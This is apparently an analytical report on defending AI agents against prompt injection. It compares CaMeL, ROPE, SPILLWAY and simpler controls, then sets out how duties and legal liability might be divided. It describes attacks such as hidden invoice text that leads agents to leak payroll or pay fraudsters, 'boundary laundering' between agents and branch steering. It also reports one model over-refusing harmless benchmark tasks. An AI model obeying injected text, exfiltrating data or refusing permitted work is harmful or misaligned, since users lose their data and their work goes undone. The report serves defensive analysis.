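| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

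Rewriting the injections made almost no difference to CaMeL. For every model, the adaptive attack's success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the rate for AgentDojo's standard attack. The same attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard, an input filter, from zero to 28 per cent on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL's privileged model has already written the program, so an injection cannot add a line to it however it is worded, whereas a filter has to recognise each new wording.

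CaMeL stopped five of the seven successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it severely reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, from 40 to 23. These numbers understate CaMeL's value because the attacker had only six tries at each injection, so an employer who looked only at them would probably do without it. With many more tries, an attacker might find wording that deceives Haiku, but still could not change CaMeL's plan.

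CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less when the models are better. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested it on 112 professional tasks in which a central agent passes work to four specialised ones. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It is plausible that stronger models do better, because the privileged model needs skill to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. Somebody must also document in advance exactly what each tool returns. The tests used no security policies, so an employer who added some would probably see fewer tasks completed.

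AgentDojo is an imperfect test of both usefulness and security. Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy, which favours a design with a fixed plan. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case in which the injection overwrites the bill the user asked the agent to pay, so no agent could complete the task. (The table above avoids this problem by counting tasks completed without an attack.) Recent models may also recognise the benchmark. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the setting with an attack.

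*The Devil is in the Context* used new attack cases instead. Attacks succeeded in 17.5 per cent of cases without a defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5 per cent of tasks with CaMeL. With one filter, attacks succeeded in 7.5 per cent of cases and the agent completed 90 per cent of tasks. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than the filter. A larger test would be needed to show which is more secure, but the difference in task completion is too large to be chance.

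### What CaMeL leaves unsolved

CaMeL controls what an agent does with data but doesn't check whether the data are true. If the clerk asks for each supplier's bank account, the seventh row may contain the fraudster's. The tag will correctly show that the number came from an invoice, but this won't distinguish it from the other numbers in the list, which also came from invoices.

A false value can also make a permitted action harmful. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to repay Joe for a bouquet Joe bought at a certain shop. The agent looks up the price online, and a page containing an injection can make it return too high a price. CaMeL's payment policy in AgentDojo requires that the recipient come from the user and be allowed to see the payment details. It has no rule about where the amount comes from, so it would permit the overpayment.

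The same policy is too strict for other requests. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy will usually block the payment because the account number came from the bill, not the user. A clerk who pays invoices would have this problem constantly. The employer could avoid it by giving the software a list of verified supplier accounts, which would also block payments to the fraudster's account, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

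The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain policies. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds access rules hard to think through, so he is nervous about leaving them to ordinary users. He hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults. Defaults would help, but the payment example suggests that the same default can be too strict for one request and too lax for another.

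When its policies don't determine whether an action is allowed, CaMeL may ask the user, who may approve a malicious request even when they have time to read it. CaMeL's tags at least let it ask a precise question, such as whether the clerk wants to send the list to an address that appears only in a letter. But the DeepMind researchers also warn that users may tire of these questions, and an office that deals with new suppliers every week would get many of them.

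Some tasks do not fit a fixed plan. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that must fetch sales figures from an online service whose old address no longer works. A useful agent would look up the new address, but an agent following a fixed plan would keep trying the old one. Fixing faulty software is even harder to plan, because each failed test determines what the programmer should look at next. With a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", a document determines the entire plan.

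The privileged model can write alternative branches into the plan, but this gives an attacker some influence. If the clerk's plan pays overdue invoices at once and holds the rest for review, a fraudster can avoid review by writing "overdue" on the invoice. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker can choose which existing branch the agent takes but cannot add a new one.

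CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together, even if each agent uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a central agent could call on a database agent and a notification agent. They planted an injection in the database and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The central agent and the database agent both followed their plans. But the central agent put the summary, which contained the injected sentence, into its instructions to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated that sentence as part of the user's request and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

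The researchers call this "boundary laundering", and their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, with the tags still attached. They tested five models on 949 attack cases each. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and none with the remedy. The remedy reduced usefulness on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still deceive it.

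### Simpler controls

An employer does not need CaMeL for every agent. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, praises a paper by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that recommends preventing agents from doing arbitrary tasks. The clerk's agent has a narrow job, so several ordinary security measures could protect it at little cost.

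Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For the clerk's summary, that is permission to read this month's invoices and nothing else. A deceived agent then could not email the payroll or delete the folder. But somebody has to adjust the access whenever the task changes, and sometimes nobody can know at the start what the task requires. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to add a new colleague to the Slack channels named in a message. The correct permission covers only that colleague and those channels, but the software cannot identify them until the agent has read the message.

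A sandbox protects whatever is outside it. If an injection leads the agent to run a harmful program, the program cannot reach the rest of the clerk's computer. The product maker can build the sandbox in, so the clerk does not have to do anything. But the sandbox does not protect the files the clerk places inside it, or limit what the agent can do in a mailbox the clerk has connected.

Limits on where an agent can send data can stop a theft even when the agent can read every file. An allowlist of the auditor and known suppliers would block an email to the fraudster. It would also prevent the agent from writing to a new supplier or researching prices on the open web until somebody extended the list. Each entry needs careful checking because an approved address may offer more than one function, as one did on Cowork's allowlist.

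The employer could also give the agent its own login and mailbox and share only the invoice folder with that account. A deceived agent would then have no access to the clerk's old emails and could not write in the clerk's name. If something went wrong, the employer could disable the account without locking the clerk out. The employer would have to share the right files and withdraw access afterwards, because an account that gradually collects the same rights as the clerk's will give little protection.

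The software can make some actions reversible by moving deleted files to a bin for 30 days, saving emails as drafts or holding payments until the next morning. This slows some tasks, but it works well against sabotage and mistaken payments if somebody notices in time, though it does not help with theft.

Meta's Rule of Two bars an unsupervised agent from combining three properties: untrusted input, access to private data, and the power to change things or contact outsiders. The clerk's agent has all three. The employer could comply by removing the email tool, or by having one session read the invoices and another send the emails. But the second session has to treat the first one's summary as untrusted input too. If it takes the summary as instructions, the grey sentence can pass into the second session, just as the injection passed between the CaMeL agents.

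The Rule of Two is a coarse kind of information-flow control. Once an agent has read an outsider's invoice, the rule treats the whole session as exposed. CaMeL tags only the values that came from the invoice, so the agent can still send the clerk's own message to a known colleague. But the Rule of Two needs no special interpreter, and an employer can check compliance from a list of the agent's tools and data. However, the rule does not prevent the sabotage that worried Willison.

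### Whether newer designs lose less

In 2026, researchers tried to keep the security of CaMeL without its fixed plan. In AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, the main agent sends a separate worker agent to read each document. The worker returns only the fields that the main agent requested, and ordinary software checks their format. The main agent can then change its plan without reading the raw text. On AgentDojo, this design completed 64.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 63.5 per cent without a defence. Isolation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19 per cent, and extra checks reduced it to 0.78 per cent. Wen and colleagues think that agents also work better without pages of irrelevant text in their input, which would explain why the defence did not reduce task completion. However, AgentSys gives up some of CaMeL's protection, because a value that an attacker puts in an expected field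 can influence the plan.

ROPE relaxes the plan in another way. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, let the agent read everything and choose its own steps, but check where the important values in each action came from. Before the task starts, a model that receives only trusted information sets a rule for each sensitive value, such as the recipient of an email. Depending on the rule, the value must appear in the user's request, in content from an authenticated source that the user named, or in the user's own records, such as a log of past payments. Ordinary software then permits an action only if every sensitive value obeys its rule:

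π(*e*) = 1 if *x*<sub>p</sub> ∈ *A*<sub>p</sub> for every sensitive value *x*<sub>p</sub>, and 0 otherwise,

where *A*<sub>p</sub> is the set of values that the rule accepts at that moment. The set can grow as the agent reads more from trusted sources, so nobody has to predict every value in advance.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to confirm a payment to the supplier Baxter at the address in Baxter's last email. A fraudster can pose as Baxter in an email, but the mail system records the real sender, so ROPE rejects any address that appears only in the fraudster's email. ROPE also rejects an address that appears only in an invoice file, even if it is genuine, because anyone could have written the file. ROPE would still block some of the clerk's legitimate work as a result.

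The researchers tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents often have to revise their plans. GPT-4o-mini completed 28 tasks without a defence and 22 with ROPE, which cut the attack success rate from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent. CaMeL completed none. These results are the clearest sign that the loss of usefulness is shrinking, but they come from the developers of ROPE, a rival to CaMeL, and *AutoDojo* has the same lead author as the ROPE study.

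ROPE's guarantee is also narrower than its attack success rate might suggest. Under its assumptions, the agent cannot fill a field covered by one of these source rules with a value that appears only in text an attacker could have written. But an injection can still lead the agent to choose the wrong supplier from the clerk's own records. The rules usually don't restrict the wording of an email, and ROPE does not cover misleading summaries.

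*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) relies on the difference between structured fields and free text instead of having a model set rules for each task. The mail system fills in an email's sender field, while an injection is normally in the body. SPILLWAY lets an agent send something to a target that the user named or that a tool returned in a structured field. A few fixed rules cover other cases, and a separate model can reconsider some refusals. No standard attack succeeded across three models and all four AgentDojo settings. The design added less than one model call and half a second per task, whereas three other defences, not including CaMeL, added between 2.2 and 13.6 calls.

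The perfect score should be treated with some caution. SPILLWAY also deletes suspicious passages before the agent reads them, and one of its deletion rules matches the template of AgentDojo's standard attack. In two of the harder tests, Lim and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had already produced, in one case against a different defence, so the attacker could not adapt to SPILLWAY. They also found that some attacks got past ROPE in three of seven settings. ROPE and SPILLWAY each performed best in the paper that introduced them, so an independent comparison would be more useful than another paper in which a developer's own defence performs best.

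ROPE's developers gave it a better adaptive test by running *AutoDojo*'s attacker directly against it. Rewriting the injections had a negligible effect on ROPE, but it raised the attack success rate against DRIFT, a design in which a model judges whether the agent may depart from its plan, from 7.1 to 28.5 per cent on one model. Xiang and colleagues accept that some decisions about changing a plan will need a model's judgement, but they want that model to receive only a structured description of the proposed change, not the text that prompted it.

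These results all come from simulated environments. The products described so far mostly use simpler controls, such as Cowork's credential check and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode comes closest to what Xiang and colleagues propose, since it judges the agent's actions without receiving the text that tools return. A full version of ROPE would require mail services and company databases to verify who wrote each piece of information, which a large employer might arrange but the clerk could not.

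The table lists what each control would require in an office like the clerk's.

| Control | Who can install it | What it needs from the user | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The employer, if the product has the settings | A clearly defined task, and requests for more access when needed | The agent misuses access that it did need, or cannot finish the job |
| Sandbox | The product maker | A choice of which files to put inside | The agent leaks files from inside, or does harm through a connected account |
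| Outbound limits | The product maker or the employer | Requests to add missing addresses | Data leave through an approved address |
| Separate account | The employer | Sharing the right files with the agent | The account collects rights until it can do as much as the user |
| Reversible actions | The product maker | Checking the results before the time limit | Nobody notices in time, or an attacker already has a copy |
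| Rule of Two | The product maker, the employer, or a user who combines tools | Separate sessions, or supervision of risky ones | Text from one session steers the next, or the agent destroys files |
| CaMeL | The product maker | A precise request, answers to confirmations and sometimes policies | A false value passes through a valid plan, or the agent leaves ordinary tasks unfinished |
| Isolated workers (AgentSys) | The product maker | Nothing extra | A worker returns a false value in an expected field |
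| Origin-based policy (ROPE, SPILLWAY) | The product maker, with help from mail and record systems | Naming the person or source to rely on | The agent uses a permitted value wrongly, or the software rejects a genuine one |

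## Who should do what: how companies, regulators and critics divide the duty

Most of these controls need the product maker or the employer to act, but that does not by itself give them a duty to do so. Companies, government agencies and critics have all published advice on who should do what, and none of them leaves the defence to the user alone. They disagree mainly about how to divide responsibility between the companies that supply agents and the organisations that buy them.

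### The AI companies' version

The large AI companies set out their view in June, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper calls agent security a shared responsibility and describes a role for each party.

| Party | What the Forum gives it |
|---|---|
| Developers of the underlying models | Anticipating likely uses, assessing general risks, helping others to add safeguards, and continuing to work on defences against injection |
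| Deployers | Sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring, checks on inputs and outputs and, where appropriate, logs |
| Providers of tools, or of the software that runs the agent's loop | Nothing beyond a definition of who they are |
| Third parties, such as online shops | Possibly detecting how much authority an agent has |
| Users | Deciding what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant |

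Tool providers get no task, which is odd because the Forum warns that a compromised tool can run malicious code and inject text into the model's input. It also warns that the AI developer may not know about a tool's weaknesses. "Deployer" is unclear too, because the Forum uses it for whoever serves the agent to users, and in the clerk's case that could be the product maker or the employer. Only the product maker can build the sandbox, and the employer decides which folder to share.

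The Forum gives users a role because the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant. It wants somebody to teach users to manage agents safely, but does not say who. It is more cautious about the value of supervision than Anthropic's help page for Cowork. It recommends asking users for confirmation before irreversible actions, but acknowledges that requests people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". It also concludes that security should not rely on detection alone, and recommends fixed limits outside the model.

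### What government agencies ask

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on 1 May, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance assigns work more precisely than the Forum does because it states which readers each part is for.

The agencies say developers should design agents with their own identities, points at which a person can intervene, and explicit limits on how far a plan may stray from what was authorised. Developers and vendors should then test agents against simulated attacks, filter inputs, verify outside tools and log actions by default. Vendors and operators (the organisations that run agents) should give agents little access at first, widen it gradually, and set constraints that the agents cannot override. The agencies address none of these recommendations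 to the person who gives the agent its tasks.

One of the agencies' scenarios is close to the clerk's case. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies would want the organisation to grant less access and check it at each use, but it can do this only if the vendor built the agent to allow it.

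The guidance draws on "secure by design", the principle that software makers should build security into a product instead of leaving customers to add it. CISA, one of the two American agencies involved, has promoted this since 2023. A related principle, "secure by default", means that the product is safe before anyone changes a setting. For agents, the six agencies take it to mean that an agent should stop and ask a human reviewer when it is uncertain. This is a weak default against prompt injection, because a model that has mistaken the grey sentence for the clerk's own instruction may not be uncertain, and reviewers approve many malicious requests. Blocking attachments to unknown addresses would be a better default, since it depends on neither the model nor a reviewer.

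David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, also gives most of the work to designers. He recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The supplier who sent the seventh invoice cannot open the clerk's folder or send email from the clerk's address, so an agent that has just read that invoice should not be able to either. He also wants security teams, and whoever in an organisation answers for the risk, to know that no product they buy will remove it completely.

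In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) began by requesting comments on agent security in January. In May, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats, and that the basic principles of cyber security still apply but need adapting. Commenters asked the government for practical guidance, help with sharing information, and standards. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position, which Amazon and Microsoft shared, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than create a new one. That would spare companies a second set of rules. The summary of comments is not guidance and does not assign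 duties to anyone.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closest to a statement about users. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, considers who should create and maintain the frameworks that govern an agent's behaviour. The ICO writes that placing "sole responsibility" for these on the end user "would not be universally applicable or suitable". Members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills to apply such frameworks without help, or to deal with problems when an agent works at a speed or complexity that is hard to follow. Suppliers should therefore have good governance in place before they sell an agent, and make sure it suits their customers and the customers' tasks.

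The ICO's wording is narrower than some accounts suggest. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, a law firm's summary, leaves out the word "sole", and the newsletter secureagentics puts a similar paraphrase in quotation marks, as if it were the regulator's own words. The ICO was not discussing who should notice a hidden sentence in an invoice, although its reasons apply there too. Organisations, including buyers, remain responsible for data protection in any agent they "develop, deploy or integrate", as the ICO puts it in the report's summary, and they should not give an agent information merely because it might be useful later.

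### Advice to leave the agent out

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, doubts that dividing duties better would be enough. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, tested whether agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI could safely check untrusted code for security problems, a job that companies advertise these agents for. Instructions injected into the material made the agents run an attacker's commands on the user's computer.

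AI Now recommends against using an agent that takes in untrusted data if the agent can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including remote services. It gives the same advice if the agent's output informs decisions critical to security or safety, or feeds an automated process that does not clean its inputs. In its view, human oversight does not change this advice, because busy people defer to the machine and tire of being prompted. Limiting an agent's autonomy may help, but AI Now thinks deployers will struggle to fully resolve problems that come from the model's design.

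The clerk's agent would probably fail this test because it reads outsiders' invoices and can use a remote email service. Without the email tool, it might pass, as long as the company did not pay suppliers directly from the summary.

AI Now's demonstration shows that the agents' safeguards failed against one attack, but it doesn't show how often they would fail. Its conclusion is too broad for agents with narrow jobs, because a design like CaMeL can stop a deceived model from sending anything. The conclusion is harder to dismiss for the coding agents AI Now tested, which have to run code to be useful and are poorly suited to following a fixed plan.

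The six agencies similarly recommend agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which seems to exclude a folder of invoices and payroll. The disagreement is sharpest over cyber defence, where AI Now advises against agents altogether. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was still encouraging organisations to explore and adopt AI to improve their security, though it listed prompt injection among the dangers of agents.

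AI Now, the harshest critic of the suppliers, gives the most immediate duty to the suppliers' customers, who are supposed to turn the product down. An employer can do that, but a small manufacturer will find it hard to judge whether an agent is safe enough when its supplier advertises it for this kind of work.

### Five reasons for giving someone a duty

Arguments about who should prevent a harm usually appeal to one or more of five facts about a party. These facts do not always point to the same party.

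**Ability to prevent the harm.** It makes little sense to require people to do what they cannot do. Only Anthropic could make Cowork reject a stranger's credential, and only Microsoft could repair Copilot. The clerk could not have done either, no matter how careful they were.

Each party knows something different about the risk. Product makers receive reports from many customers and can see which attacks work. Employers know which suppliers are genuine and which files would be most damaging to lose. The clerk using the agent knows what the task was, which can help determine whether an unusual request is legitimate, but only if the software prompts the clerk to review it.

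**Cost of prevention.** Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whom economists call the least-cost avoider. The idea is attractive because it places responsibility where a given amount of safety costs society least, without requiring anyone to have been wicked or careless.

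For an agent, the answer depends on which part of a control one looks at. Suppose a control costs *F* to build, the product has *N* customers, and fitting the control to one customer costs *s*. The cost per customer is

*F*/*N* + *s*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a limit on who may receive the clerk's files costs $1 million to build and the product has 50,000 business customers, or $20 per customer. Somebody must then list each customer's genuine recipients. The product maker would have to question every company, at perhaps $300 each, while an employer could export the list from its accounts for $50. The cheapest arrangement is for the product maker to build the limit and the employer to fill in the names, which costs $70 per customer instead of the $320 it would cost if the product maker did both. A check that works identically for everyone, such as the one on Cowork's credentials,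 needs nothing from the employer, so the whole duty belongs with the product maker.

**Control over defaults** is one reason to give a party more of the duty. Many customers never change a setting, so whoever chooses the default largely decides how secure they are. SQL injection declined once programmers had better defaults, which suggests this reason deserves a good deal of weight. An employer takes over some of this control when it sets up an agent for its staff.

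**Gain from the product.** It seems fair that those who profit from a risky product should pay to make it safer. The product maker earns the subscription and the employer saves labour, whereas the clerk may only be expected to process more invoices. But gain is a better guide to who should pay for a control than to who should carry it out. A shareholder in the product maker also profits, and can do nothing about the grey sentence.

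For the worst failures described so far, the first four reasons mostly support making the product maker responsible for defence. On questions of access, they support making the employer responsible. They rarely support giving the duty to the clerk.

### Objections to putting suppliers first

A product maker can object that it cannot know every setting in which people will use its agent. A limit that protects a customer handling medical records would only annoy one summarising public reports.

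The objection is right that a product maker cannot know which names belong on a customer's allowlist, but the product should still have one. A maker that cannot predict what a customer needs can start with the restrictive setting and let the customer relax it, since a blocked email is easier to fix than a stolen file. The maker also knows how it advertises the product, so Anthropic could expect customers to give Cowork financial documents. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that model developers can anticipate the likely uses of their models.

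A related objection is that users choose what to connect to an agent, such as their mailbox, and a third-party tool may create a danger that no supplier intended. Willison, who usually sides with users, accepts this objection for people who combine tools themselves.

Users do have a duty here, because they make this choice calmly and before any attack. But how well they choose depends on the information the product gives them. The agent's software has a list of the connected tools, so it could warn users when a new one would complete Willison's three conditions for data theft, and block outside messages by default. The Forum describes a middle course that some companies already take, which is to offer a directory of vetted tools but still let customers add their own and try them in a sandbox before giving them real data. A user who then connects an unvetted tool to a mailbox has made a real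 decision, unlike somebody who clicked "connect" on a screen that mentioned only convenience.

Strict duties could also drive out small companies and volunteers. A large company can hire outside attackers and keep engineers on call, while a volunteer who builds a free AI agent may have only a few spare evenings. Under the formula, a $1 million control costs $10,000 per customer if a product has 100 customers instead of 50,000. Rules that only the largest companies can afford would leave customers with fewer products to choose from and perhaps fewer outsiders able to inspect how agents work.

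Small makers should still have some duties, because a stolen payroll is just as harmful when the agent was free. Their duties could cover inexpensive measures, such as blocking outside connections by default, stating plainly what the agent does not protect against, and publishing a way to report flaws. They could also share components such as an open-source sandbox, so that *N* becomes the number of all their customers together and the cost per customer falls. When a company adapts free software for its own staff, it gains much of a product maker's control over the code, and it is reasonable for the duties to move with that control. A popular free agent that individuals install at home and a volunteer maintains is still a hard case, because those individuals are the least able to protect themselves and nobody involved has money for more than basic safeguards.

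The last objection is that people who feel fully protected may become careless. Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where someone who will not bear a loss has less reason to avoid it. If the clerk's employer believed that the product maker would prevent or pay for every theft, it might connect the payroll without considering the risk.

Moral hazard among users matters only to the extent that their care would have prevented harm. People rarely detect injections even when they consider themselves vigilant, so little is lost if protection makes them less watchful. Care does make a difference when they choose what to connect to an agent, so it makes sense for users and employers to keep that duty even when the product is well protected. If a control stops nine attacks in ten, customers would have to expose themselves to ten times as many attacks before losses returned to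 their old level. Moral hazard also affects suppliers, because a company whose customers bear the losses has less reason to repair a known flaw quickly.

### Whether "shared responsibility" names any duties

Responsibility is shared in one sense, because everyone in the clerk's case can do something about the attack. Any single defence can fail, and no party controls all of them. The Frontier Model Forum sensibly says that guidance should be specific to each actor and the layers it controls.

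But most of the Forum's text on the parties describes what they "can" do and sets no minimum. After the theft, each could therefore blame somebody else. The model developer could say that it was still working on injection and that the employer had allowed outside email. The product maker could cite its warnings, and the employer could cite the product's reputation. All three could add that the clerk was supposed to supervise. All of this might be true, and it still would not identify who should have stopped the theft.

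In fairness, the Forum presents its brief as a preliminary overview rather than a rulebook. The same phrase has worked reasonably well in cloud computing, where providers typically secure the buildings and machines while customers control who can access their data. That division is useful because each side knows what the other will not do. An equivalent for the clerk's agent would read something like "The product maker blocks attachments to any address not on the employer's list. The employer keeps the list up to date." The product maker would then be at fault if files went to an address that was not on the list, and the employer would be at fault if they went to a fraudster whom somebody had added without checking.

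The six agencies come closer to this, but they address much of their advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators together, so a vendor and an operator could each assume that the other had set the constraints. The agencies also recommend that organisations define in their policies who owns the risk, which would at least settle who is responsible within the clerk's company.

Even well-defined duties are of little use if nobody can reconstruct what happened. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. In the clerk's case, a log showing only that the clerk's account sent the files would suggest that the clerk was to blame. A log showing that the clerk asked for a summary, and that the agent opened the seventh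 invoice just before it sent the email, would point to the invoice and the missing limit. The product maker has to create this record, because neither the employer nor the clerk can add it afterwards. The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to the logs, so a deceived agent cannot erase the evidence.

### The invoice, control by control

The same invoice can reach people in different positions. A consumer might use the agent to list household bills. The clerk uses an agent that the company chose. A software developer at the same company might run an agent on the invoice folder after switching off its sandbox and permission checks to save time. The table applies the five reasons to each person.

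| Control | Consumer | Employee whose company chose the agent | Developer who switched protections off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore the grey sentence | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer |
| Stop files going to unknown addresses | Product maker, by default | Product maker builds the limit; employer lists the recipients | The developer, if the product explained what switching it off would allow |
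| Limit which files the agent can open | Product maker starts with no access; consumer picks a folder | Employer | The developer, within limits the employer sets |
| Vet connected tools | Product maker, through a directory; consumer for anything added from outside it | Employer | The developer |
| Make deletions reversible | Product maker | Product maker; employer keeps backups | The developer keeps backups |
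| Check a supplier's bank account before paying | Consumer, against an earlier bill | Employer provides verified numbers; clerk compares them | Whoever makes the payment |
| Keep a log and act on reports | Product maker | Product maker and employer; clerk reports anything odd | Product maker for flaws in the product; the developer for the altered setup |

A consumer has no employer to set up the agent, so the product maker also has to do this, through default settings. The ICO's doubts about the public's knowledge and skills apply most directly to consumers. They have no list of approved suppliers, but the product maker could have the agent treat people the user has written to before as known recipients and ask only about new ones. The consumer would keep two duties that need no technical skill, choosing which folder to share and comparing an unfamiliar account number with the one on an earlier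 bill.

The clerk has even less control than the consumer because the clerk chose neither the agent nor its permissions. The employer chose both and saves money as a result, so it has the deployer's duties. It can reasonably ask the clerk to compare account numbers before a payment, provided it supplies verified numbers and allows time for the work. It can also reasonably ask the clerk to report anything strange, but not to find a sentence in pale text among forty invoices. A small manufacturer may have no security staff, which puts it in a position closer to the consumer's, so the product maker should not assume that every business customer has an administrator who will read the settings.

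The developer has the knowledge and control that the clerk lacks, and took a deliberate step that made the theft easier. If the sandbox would have blocked the email to the fraudster, most of the responsibility for that loss lies with the developer. That responsibility could be reduced if the developer switched off only the permission prompts and reasonably expected the sandbox to keep working, if the warning was vague about what would change, or if the theft used a flaw like the one in Cowork's allowlist, which would have let the files out with every protection on.

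Product makers also know that many people switch protections off; Anthropic knows this from its own figures. They can keep the outbound limits in place when permission prompts are off, so that users who are tired of approving actions don't lose the sandbox too. Because the files belong to the company and not the developer, the employer has good reason to prevent developers from changing those limits on any machine with access to payroll.

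## Who pays when a hijacked agent causes a loss

A fraudster who hijacks an agent is normally liable for the loss, but victims can rarely find the fraudster or recover the money. In practice, the loss falls on the victim, the victim's employer, a bank or one of the companies behind the agent. No court appears to have published a ruling on which of them must pay after a prompt injection. Legislation and official comments settle some points. Others have a plausible interpretation that no court has tested, and some remain open.

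Three hypothetical losses raise most of the issues. In the first, a hijacked agent destroys a consumer's photographs. In the second, it pays a consumer's money to an attacker, and in the third, it leaks a company's customer records.

### The destroyed photographs

In January 2027, a consumer in the EU subscribes to a newly released agent and asks it to sort 15 years of family photographs. Hidden text in a downloaded guide to organising albums makes the agent delete the whole folder, and the consumer has no backup.

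The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people claim for damage from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software counts as a product even when customers use it only through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software developed and supplied outside any business is exempt. A consumer harmed by a volunteer's free, open-source agent would therefore have no claim under the directive, unless a company had built the agent into its own product.

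Agents released earlier stay under the old 1985 rules. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that a later "substantial modification or update" may bring them under the new ones. Under the directive itself, unless product safety rules set another threshold, an update counts only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. Giving an old agent the power to delete files might count, but a routine security fix would not. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count.

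Each EU country also has to pass the directive into national law, because a directive alone cannot impose duties on a private company. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, although ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The directive covers the destruction of data, but not if the consumer also used the data for work, even occasionally. If the consumer could restore the photographs from a backup at no cost, there would normally be no material loss to compensate. Without a backup, the consumer could claim the price of professional data recovery. National law determines whether the consumer can also claim for the photographs' sentimental value, so a successful claim might bring in very little.

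The consumer would first have to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. A weakness in cybersecurity can make a product defective, but no court has decided whether vulnerability to prompt injection is enough. The manufacturer could argue that every agent has this weakness and that the companies openly say so. The consumer would have a stronger case by pointing to a missing control. For example, an agent that can permanently delete thousands of files without asking first or moving them to a bin lacks a familiar protection that is easy to add. The manufacturer could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence looks weak because researchers have publicly described prompt injection since 2022.

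Proving the case would be easier than under ordinary rules. If the consumer's claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the consumer only has to show that a defect is likely.

The manufacturer owes just as much even if an attacker helped cause the deletion. The European Parliament and Council illustrate this rule with the example of somebody exploiting a security weakness.

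A court may, however, reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the damage, for instance by negligently failing to install a security update. Whether ignoring a warning counts as fault probably depends on the warning. A general notice telling users to watch for suspicious actions cannot make a defective agent safe, and manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable mistakes, including lapses of concentration. On a plausible reading, a consumer who overlooks an odd action after such a notice is not at fault, particularly since most people in the HAT-Lab experiment overlooked the attacks.

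A consumer who clicked "yes" when the agent asked whether to delete 4,000 photographs permanently would be in a weaker position. If data recovery cost €800 and the court found the consumer a quarter to blame, the compensation would be €600. The directive does not fix such shares or settle whether a hurried click on the fiftieth prompt of the day is negligent.

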